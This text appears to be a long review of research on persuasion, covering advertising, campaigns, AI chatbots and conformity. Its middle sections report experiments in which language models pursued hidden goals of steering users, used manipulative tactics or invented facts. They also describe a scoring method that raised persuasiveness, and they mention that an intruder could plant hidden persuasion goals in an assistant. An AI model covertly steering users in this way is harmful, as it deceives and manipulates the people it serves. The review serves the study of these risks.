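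Later work has described similar behaviour without repeating the experiments. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companion chatbots ended every turn with another question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. When one student left for school, his companion wished him a good day and asked to hear all about it that night. This message doesn't discourage him from leaving, so a test limited to the moment of goodbye would probably miss its effect on whether he comes back. Not all models keep the user talking. In a role-play from *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companion chatbots, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite let a user go as soon as he asked, though this was only one conversation with one model.

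## Advertising and political messages

An advertisement loses most of its potential effect because it has to reach people who are busy with something else, and it is often meant to influence what they do days or weeks later. Checkout pages and companion chatbots don't have to overcome this distraction, since they act on people who are already using them.

### From broadcast to behaviour

Suppose the newspaper advertises its annual plan on television in a city of a million people. The advertisement produces a sale only if a person completes five steps. The rates in the table are invented.

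| Step | What has to happen | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The advertisement plays in front of her | 50% | 500,000 |
| Attention | She notices what it is offering | 40% | 200,000 |
| Acceptance | She believes the plan would suit her | 10% | 20,000 |
| Memory | She still remembers it when she next thinks about buying news | 25% | 5,000 |
| Action | She subscribes | 20% | 1,000 |

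Half the city saw the advertisement, but only 0.1% of residents subscribed. Convincing twice as many attentive viewers would raise that share only to 0.2%, because it is the product of the rates at each step from seeing the advertisement to subscribing.

Even this calculation can be too optimistic, because the people who pass one step may be the least likely to pass the next. Political enthusiasts see many campaign advertisements but have long since decided how to vote, while undecided voters may avoid political news altogether. The political scientist John Zaller's Receive-Accept-Sample model describes a similar chain. As Guess and Coppock (2020) summarise it, people absorb new information only under certain conditions, and later form an opinion from whichever considerations come to mind.

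Researchers who show volunteers an advertisement and question them a minute later should expect larger effects than researchers who count votes or sales, because the volunteers are certain to have seen the advertisement and have had little time to forget it.

### Why people who see an advertisement buy more

Comparing people who click on an advertisement with people who don't can overstate its effect, because some of those who click would have bought the product anyway. Suppose 10% of people who click on a newspaper's advertisement in a search engine subscribe, compared with 1% of other visitors to its website. Many of those who clicked had searched for the newspaper by name because they already meant to subscribe, and without the advertisement they would have clicked the unpaid link just below it. If 9.8% of the people who clicked would have subscribed anyway, the advertisement added only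 0.2 percentage points. The difference between the two groups is nine points, which is 45 times the true effect.

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reported large field experiments at the online marketplace eBay, in which the returns from search advertising were only a fraction of what non-experimental methods had suggested. Advertisements shown to people who had searched for eBay by name had no measurable short-term benefit. With other search terms, the advertisements influenced new and occasional customers, but most of the money was spent on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

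Television advertising has a similar problem, because companies advertise most where and when their products already sell well. A soup maker that advertises in winter will see sales rise with its advertising even if nobody watches the ads.

### Television advertising for 288 brands

Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 large American brands of packaged goods, using weekly sales from 12,671 stores between 2010 and 2014. Their model for each brand was roughly

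log(sales) = β × log(1 + advertising stock) + other factors.

The advertising stock is the sum of the past year's advertising in the local area, with each week weighted at 90% of the week after it. The other factors include the store, the season, prices and competitors' advertising. The coefficient β is approximately the advertising elasticity, the percentage change in present and future sales that results from 1% more advertising.

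Companies buy as much as 80% of television advertising well in advance and often in bulk, so how much a particular city sees in a particular week depends partly on which slots were available. The researchers used this variation in place of a randomised experiment. As a check, they compared neighbouring counties on either side of the borders between television markets and got nearly identical results.

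The median advertising elasticity was 0.014, meaning that 1% more advertising raised sales by about 0.014%. By comparison, a 1% price cut raised the median brand's sales by about 1.6%. The mean elasticity was 0.023, and two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Without adjustment for place, season or time, the median would have been 0.030. Earlier reviews of published studies had reported averages above 0.15, but randomised trials of 141 brands in the 1980s had found an average of 0.05 for established products.

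A typical brand in Shapiro and colleagues' sample sells $341 million a year and spends $10.5 million on television advertising. If its advertising elasticity is 0.014, spending 10% more on advertising costs $1.05 million and raises sales by about 0.14%, or $477,000. At a 30% profit margin, the brand earns back $143,000 and loses about 86 cents of each extra dollar. Across the sample, the median loss on advertising in a given week was 88%, and more than 80% of brands lost money on it.

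Compared with no advertising at all, the whole advertising schedule was profitable for about a third of these brands. For 58%, the data could not settle whether it made or lost money, so the findings do not show that most of the brands should stop advertising. Most of the brands were also well established, and an advertisement can do more for an unknown product. To explain why companies overspend, the researchers suggest that managers may trust misleading comparisons or fear for their jobs if their campaigns turn out to be unprofitable.

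### The effect of one more campaign advertisement

In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks between March and election day, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch either campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. More than nine in ten of those who watched a campaign advertisement remembered doing so.

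On average, an advertisement moved opinions of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Attacks worked about as well as praise, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

The evidence that all advertisements have small effects on votes is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An advertisement two standard deviations above the average would gain almost 5 points, which would be large in a close race. But the estimate of the standard deviation is so uncertain that the data are also compatible with no variation.

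The experiments measured the effect of one extra viewing in a campaign that broadcast advertisements hundreds of thousands of times. The total effect of a campaign could be much larger, particularly since people in the most contested states, who see the most advertisements, were not clearly less responsive than others.

### Contact close to an election

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and similar studies of real American campaigns, which used letters, phone calls, visits and advertisements. The table gives the average effects on support for the campaign's side.

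| Type of contact | Effect (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Vote on a ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

In the last two months before a general election, a campaign wins over about one in every 800 people it contacts, by the best estimate. Earlier contact often seems to work, but the effect fades. In one study of television advertising, support rose by 5.4 points at first, but a later measurement found no gain.

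Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies of their own with a national canvassing organisation, and the average effect was again zero. Canvassers talked to voters face to face, so the message reached them and must have failed at acceptance or a later step in the chain.

The paper's explanation is that voters in a general election already have party labels to guide them, and by the final weeks they have heard most of the arguments they care about. A ballot measure, such as a proposed tax change, has no party label, and voters may know little about it. Party labels don't help voters choose in primaries either, because the candidates belong to the same party. The paper describes the effects in primaries as clearly significant, but the interval includes zero, so the evidence from ballot measures is stronger.

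In exceptional cases, campaigns have persuaded voters even late in general elections, when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find people who might change sides because of them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that canvassers in one state gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations by using early experiments to identify such people.

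### Six weeks without political advertisements

Researchers can measure the combined effect of many advertisements by removing them all. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements with other advertisements for a random group on each. On Facebook, the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

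Removing political ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of Donald Trump. For opinions of Trump, the results rule out an effect larger than 0.024 standard deviations. The paper gives the limit for turnout as 0.0069 "percentage points", but the paper's other calculations use such figures as proportions, so the limit is probably 0.69 percentage points.

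Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade. The parties mainly reached their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than those who had already decided.

The findings on votes are less conclusive. Removing both parties' advertisements could have effects that cancel out, so Allcott and colleagues also looked at each party's supporters separately. They estimated that seeing the advertisements gained a user's own party 2 net votes per 100 people (95% interval −0.2 to 4.2), counting a switch from one candidate to the other as two net votes.

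That interval includes both zero and effects large enough to decide a close election. The best estimate is 14 net votes per $1,000 of advertising, with an upper limit of 30. An earlier study of television advertising estimated about six. The experiment therefore rules out very large effects but does not show that campaigns wasted their money.

Most earlier experiments on online advertising were far less precise. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomly assigned advertisements to voting precincts, where people saw them more than 1.1 million times, and found little effect on the vote. Allcott and colleagues calculate that this result has a margin of error of about 16 votes per 1,000 viewings, compared with 0.4 in the Facebook experiment.

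### Do arguments backfire?

Coppock (2022), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from a series of randomised experiments that backfiring, in which a message moves people away from the position it supports, is "rare to nonexistent". People with very different opinions tend to move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. This differs from the common expectation that a political argument from the other side may only make opponents more stubborn.

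One of the experiments, described in a 2019 draft of the book, used a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax. About 1,000 online workers and a separate sample of policy professionals took part, and a random half of each group read the article. Republicans favoured a flat tax more than Democrats did to begin with, by over one point on a seven-point scale among the online workers and about 2.5 points among the professionals. The article increased support among both Republicans and Democrats by between half a point and one point.

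Coppock puts the typical effect of an article or video at about 5 percentage points. Between a third and a half of it remains after ten days. Five points is much more than most campaigns achieve in a general election, but participants in these experiments had to read or watch the message. They were also asked about policies, such as a flat tax, and people change their minds about policies more easily than they switch their vote to another party.

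People may believe that arguments backfire partly because they confuse how someone feels about a message or the person delivering it with how the message changes their views on the issue. In Coppock's example, an uncle argues for tougher border security at a family dinner and infuriates his progressive relative. She likes him much less afterwards, but becomes slightly more supportive of spending on border security. An angry reply is therefore poor evidence that a message failed to influence someone.

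A person can become slightly more opposed to a border wall when she associates it with people whose views she finds repellent. Coppock calls this a group cue and distinguishes it from information. *Endorsements vs. Information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic and found evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion. A health agency that recruits a divisive politician to promote a vaccine may therefore put off some of the people it would have persuaded with facts alone.

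Shifting two groups' opinions by the same amount in the same direction also does not bring them closer together. If an article raises support for a policy from 30% to 35% among Democrats and from 60% to 65% among Republicans, the gap is still 30 points. When the two groups read different articles, the gap can grow even if nobody resists the evidence. The experiments compare group averages, so they may miss a message backfiring for a few people in a group that moves towards it overall.

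### Small effects on many people

In an election with 10 million eligible voters, a shift of 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 people. Suppose the winner leads by 15,000 votes. If 10,000 of the winner's voters had switched to the loser, the margin would have changed by 20,000 and the loser would have won by 5,000. If the loser had instead persuaded 10,000 non-voting supporters to vote, the winner would still have won by 5,000.

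An effect of 0.1 percentage points is almost impossible to measure. A simple experiment would need about 3.9 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 50.1%. Kalla and Broockman reasonably describe their average effect of 0.13 percentage points as zero, but if that average were exact, a campaign that contacted 10 million people would gain 13,000 votes. Their confidence interval allows anything from a loss of 29,000 votes to a gain of 55,000.

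Opposing campaigns can cancel each other out. If each side wins 10,000 voters from the other, neither gains from its spending, but if one side stopped campaigning, the margin would shift by 20,000 votes against it. The campaigns only partly cancel out if one side reaches more people or has better advertisements. They don't cancel out when nobody argues the opposite case, as with most vaccination reminders, or when both sides want the same thing. If two parties each get their own supporters to the polls, their efforts may cancel out in the result but still raise turnout.

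Cancellation between rival campaigns does not explain why individual experiments find such small effects. When a campaign sends letters to randomly chosen homes, a rival cannot target its response at those homes unless it knows which they are. Shapiro and colleagues likewise held competitors' advertising constant when they estimated the elasticity of each brand's sales to its advertising.

For a company, the value of a small effect depends on what it costs to produce. If the newspaper advertised to 10 million people and 0.1% of them bought the annual plan as a result, it would take in £600,000. A £300,000 campaign could be a good investment, but a £1 million campaign with the same effect would lose money in the first year.

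## Persuasion in conversation with AI

Someone typing replies to a chatbot has seen its message and is paying attention to it, while advertisements lose most of their audience at those two steps. Conversation can also make the argument more convincing. If a visitor to the newspaper's sign-up page types that he would forget to cancel, a chatbot can answer that objection and then the next one, whereas a fixed page has to be written without knowing his objections. A chatbot can also produce facts faster than a human seller could look them up. In a typical conversation in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68.

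The largest study of persuasive conversations with AI is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade participants of a set position in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the effect is the difference in average final ratings between them and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points means that the average rating moved by a tenth of the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides, so these figures are not directly comparable with the effects of campaigns on votes.

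A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points and the conversation by another 3.6. But people can read 200 words in about a minute, so part of the advantage may come from eight more minutes of argument rather than from the interaction itself. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly 3 to 4 points. Coppock found that a similar share of the effect of articles and videos remained after only ten days.

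### What makes a model more persuasive

The table gives the main results from Hackenburg and colleagues, in points on the 0–100 scale.

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the model's initial training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
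| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first row comes from a line fitted across all the models:

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation).

On this estimate, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed by more than that, because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The formula therefore does not reliably predict how persuasive the next commercial model will be.

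The researchers also tried to train persuasiveness directly. Having models imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no detectable difference. A second method worked better. They trained a separate scoring model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then used it at every turn:

1. The chatbot writes at least 12 possible replies.
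2. The scoring model estimates how persuasive each would be, given the conversation so far.
3. The participant sees only the reply with the highest score.

With this method, Hackenburg and colleagues raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore does not need access to a leading company's best model. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their 12 replies were more alike, which left less to choose from.

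Personal information added the least to persuasion. The researchers gave models a participant's first rating and the reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age, gender and political party. No version increased persuasion by more than one point. This may be because people reveal their objections as they talk, which soon gives the chatbot much of the information a profile could have provided.

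### Facts, true and false

Of eight prompting strategies, telling the chatbot to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible worked better than two techniques that human campaigners use: moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (asking about people's experiences and listening without judging them). These techniques may still work for human canvassers, since people may doubt that a chatbot's sympathy is real.

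Across the strategies, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when given the information prompt and fewer than 10 when given the other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

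However, the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt can change a conversation in other ways. Their scoring method also raised the open models' effect by 2.3 points while adding only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point, so the scoring model must have favoured something besides the number of facts.

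Chen and colleagues used the same information prompt with later models and found no overall benefit. The prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition or calling their representative, had the strongest association, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who already sounds convinced. Dense factual argument is therefore a good explanation for the 2025 study's results, but it may not hold for every model.

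The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after checking that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. This version was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. Picking the most persuasive replies lowered the accuracy of open models by 2.2 points.

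The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations with these settings had 22.5 checkable claims on average, of which 30% (nearly seven) were inaccurate. In the average condition, conversations had 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

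The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors may become more common when a model has to produce many claims quickly. If so, developers might be able to remove them without making the model much less persuasive. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without reducing persuasiveness.

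A chatbot can also mislead people with a one-sided selection of true facts, and a conversation that contains a mistake can still correct a much larger one. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to a language model lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the change lasted. Persuasion made people's beliefs more accurate in this case, and factual argument seems to have been the main reason. The outcome depended on the goal the researchers had given the model.

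### From opinions to actions

People can change their answer on a survey with almost no effort. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI also change what people do. The study collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the UK. Chatbots tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, without revealing this aim. To sign, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling.

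In the first study (September 2025), the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second (March 2026), newer models and prompts designed to encourage action raised it by 19.7 points. The effects on donations were smaller. People in the first study gave the organisation 8p more of their bonus, and those in the second were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25p donation to it. The control group had not discussed the petition, so a leaflet or a short film about the cause might have produced part of these effects.

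The conversations raised both signing and support for the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. In the first study, giving information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by about as much as the other prompts did. In the second, giving information was the least effective strategy for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

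These correlations are based on 15 and 8 data points, so their 95% intervals are wide (about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8) and a moderate link is still possible. The strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes any link harder to detect.

Opinions moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the effect on signing was concentrated among those who did. Someone who already rates the protection of trees at 6 out of 7 can hardly become more favourable but may never have signed anything, while someone who moves from 2 to 4 has shifted considerably but still has no reason to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the upper limit of the rating scale had created this pattern and found that it had not.

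Opinion studies can therefore show that a chatbot changes minds, but not which chatbot or prompt will change behaviour most. The 2025 results on size, training and prompts have this limitation because they all rest on opinion ratings. A company that tested its models only on opinions could miss one that was unusually good at getting sympathisers to act. Signing a petition is also easy, so neither study shows that a conversation could persuade people to vote or get vaccinated.

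### Manipulative tactics in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues measured both beliefs and actions, and counted manipulative tactics. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

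In each experiment, about a third of the participants read cards that favoured one side. Another third talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them to that side but was instructed not to deceive them. With the last third, the model was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. The first three rows of the table show how many of the people who started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

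| Outcome | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

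The model had by far its largest effect on the choice of fund. People can easily change a preference between two funds they have just heard of, so this result may be weak evidence of how a model would affect decisions about a real pension. The effects on behaviour were smaller than those on beliefs, and the differences in donations and supplement purchases could be due to chance.

Differences between the cards account for some of the gap between domains. The health cards looked like reviews from other users and were unusually persuasive, which made them harder for the model to outperform. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because its safety training kept it from straying far from the information in its instructions. Different cards or a different model could change the order of the three domains.

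In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. People switched sides about equally often, at 49% and 46%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the health conversations, the instruction to manipulate raised switching from 41% to 55%. But Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether tactics caused the increase. Participants in the health experiments also rated the model as more knowledgeable when it had this instruction.

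People were less likely to move towards the model's position after it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so after it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when people were already resisting. The counts of tactics are also rough, because the researchers detected tactics with a language model that matched human ratings in only 57% of difficult cases. The number of tactics a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will persuade, though it still matters if trying to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong in itself.

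Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to take the actions in the policy and health experiments, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. This comparison pools people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so the difference may reflect how people in each country respond to such studies in general rather than how they respond to AI.

### Advisers that are always wrong

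Most participants in these experiments talked to a chatbot only once or twice, whereas regular users have time to learn whether to trust theirs. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn this. American students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to invent facts. Depending on the condition, it was right always, half the time or never in the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

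The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation. In some groups, students learned the correct answer after every conversation.

| Students | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
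| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to discount a bad adviser, though not completely. Those who received no feedback trusted a bad adviser about as much as a good one (the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance). Trust began high and fell only when students saw that the adviser had been wrong.

Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the unsure students would have switched by chance because they had so little confidence in their first answer, so the figures for this group are less alarming than they look. The lower half of the table is stronger evidence. The students there had first answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, so everyone who adopted the adviser's answer gave up a correct belief.

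In that experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of students, while a single line stating the supposed answer persuaded 17%. Much of the effect therefore came from the explanations, even though the adviser was arguing for something false. Unsure students were no easier to persuade of true answers than of false ones, and in the first experiment their accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. Knowledge gave some protection. In the first conversation, about a question that students had answered confidently, the adviser persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

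The students had nothing at stake, could not look anything up and faced questions that people usually get wrong about half the time. Real assistants are also rarely wrong on every question. But people tend to ask about things they do not know, and someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a diet or a career may not find out for years whether it was good. In this respect, everyday use is closer to the situation of the groups that got no feedback.

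### Are models more persuasive than people?

Research comparing AI with human persuaders appears to conflict. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was close to zero, at g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that every model they tested was more persuasive than a campaign video.

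| Comparison | AI | Human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues, 12 comparisons | Messages and chats, GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 | Mostly messages, some chats and videos | No average difference |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Chats, four models from 2025 | Video of 30–60 seconds | 20.3 against 13.5 points |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | Chats, the same four models | Video from an earlier study | 13.6 against 5.9 points |
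| Jones and colleagues, quiz questions | Chats | Chats with other participants | 83% against 65% persuaded |

Format is one possible explanation for the gap. Most comparisons in the meta-analysis were between two written messages, while Chen and colleagues compared a conversation of about seven turns with a video of a minute or less. The 2025 study in *Science* found that a model changes opinions more in conversation than with a single message, so the longer exchange probably explains some of the gap.

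The meta-analysis has too few studies to measure the effect of conversational format. Format alone made no significant difference. In a model that also included the topic and the type of AI, conversation had a large advantage of 0.49, but this model fitted five predictors to only 12 results. GPT-3 also appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 in this model, which suggests that the model was fitting noise. The paper lists five interactive comparisons in one place and four in another.

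Newer models may also be more persuasive. In an earlier study, Chen, Kalla and other colleagues compared an older Claude model with a campaign video in a very similar setting and found no significant difference. That study supplied nearly half the participants in the meta-analysis. Because it also compared a chat with a video, format alone cannot explain why the later models were more persuasive than video.

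The evidence for progress is strongest on immigration, where Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to the chatbot or the video in the same experiment. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so they used the result from their earlier study, which they reduced from 9.7 points to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. That adjustment accounts for about half of the models' apparent lead. Their second experiment, with newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had no human comparison.

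Results also depend on which people the AI is compared with. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of early research, describes a debate experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as its human opponents, and more persuasive when it had some personal information about the listener. Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers in the same chat format. The AI did better, but the human advisers were other participants with no special skill. Jones and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which models were about as persuasive as political consultants and expert debaters.

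The results are therefore more consistent than they first appear. Recent models in conversation are more persuasive than short advertisements and ordinary people, and about as persuasive as experts. It is uncertain how much of the change since 2024 comes from better models, because no study here tested old and new models against the same human opponents in the same format. A model that only matches a professional canvasser could still have more total influence, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

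### Participants were paid to pay attention

All these experiments gave people a reason to take part, usually money and sometimes course credit. In the 2025 study, participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee but stayed for seven on average, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had already set aside time for a survey, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade people to open the chat.

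The effect on everyone a campaign invites is

share who talk × effect on those who talk.

Suppose a charity emails a million people and 1% of them have a conversation as effective as those in the second petition study. The 10,000 conversations would produce 1,970 extra signatures, a rise of about 0.2 percentage points among everyone emailed. A letter to the same million people that raised signing by 1.4 points, the average effect of the American nudge units' trials, would produce 14,000.

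People who choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot would also differ from a paid sample. Opponents of the cause are unlikely to spend nine minutes discussing it there, so a campaign trying to change minds would miss most of the people it needs to reach. This matters less for a campaign seeking signatures or donations, because the sympathisers who would open the chat are the people most likely to sign or donate afterwards.

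An AI assistant that people already use does not have to compete for their attention in this way. Jones and colleagues cite 2025 research that counted more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, most of whose messages asked for information or practical guidance. If a company or an intruder gave such an assistant a hidden goal, the assistant could pursue it while answering questions people had chosen to ask. The political experiments did not test this, because they began with a topic the researchers had picked.

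## Conformity, obedience and fraud

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments gave people reasons, good or bad, for changing their minds. A group can change what someone says without giving a reason, just by agreeing on an answer. Someone in authority can do it with an order, and a swindler can do it by impersonating someone in authority.

### Asch's lines

The psychologist Solomon Asch described the classic demonstration of group pressure in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). It went as follows:

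1. Seven to nine male students sit in a classroom and look at two cards. One card has a single line on it. The other has three lines, one of which is the same length as the first.
2. Each student says aloud which line matches, in the order in which they are sitting. All but one are secretly working with the experimenter, and the real participant answers near the end.
3. For the first two rounds everybody gives the right answer.
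4. From the third round on, the others usually agree on the same wrong line. They do so in 12 of the 18 rounds.

In Asch's experiments, 123 participants matched lines by length in groups that sometimes gave a wrong answer. They repeated the group's wrong answer in 36.8% of those rounds, whereas people make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time without group pressure. About a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, while some did nearly every time.

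Asch then varied the group. The figure for subjects with a truthful partner is approximate, because Asch reports only that errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate.

| Who the participant faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, but with one truthful partner | about 9% |
| A majority, plus a dissenter who was even more wrong | 9% |

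Increasing the size of the group beyond three people hardly affected conformity, but a single dissenter greatly reduced it. A dissenter who picked an even worse line than the majority reduced conformity about as much as one who answered correctly. When a partner who had been answering correctly joined the majority halfway through, participants began to conform about as often as if they had never had a partner.

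Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's basic experiment in Bern with 210 students, each tested alongside five actors. About half of the students received only a flat fee, and their error rate was 33%. The rest also earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and their error rate was 25%. The study confirms that a unanimous group exerts pressure, but it did not test whether a dissenter reduces that pressure. Franzen and Mader also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%.

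Franzen and Mader also asked the students five yes-or-no questions about politics after the actors had answered. When the actors wanted more power for trade unions, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors did not. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap, which Franzen and Mader call a conformity rate of 38%, is between two groups pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each changed the answers of about 19 in 100 participants.

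The questions were mild, and few students would have thought much about them. *The Limits of Conformity*, by Franzen and Wöhner, reports a later experiment with 201 residents of Bern, which found that the general population conformed almost as much as students. People conformed less when the statements were extreme, and more when the actors were well dressed and had prestigious jobs.

Asch's participants also often answered independently. In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) criticises textbooks for stressing that roughly 75% of participants conformed at least once while passing over the two thirds of answers that were correct. Both figures are accurate, but the 75% includes participants who gave only one wrong answer in twelve.

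### Going along and being convinced

A student who names the wrong line may believe the others, which psychologists call acceptance, or may only want to avoid standing out, which they call compliance. Asch found both when he interviewed participants. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right, while others said they had not wanted to spoil the results.

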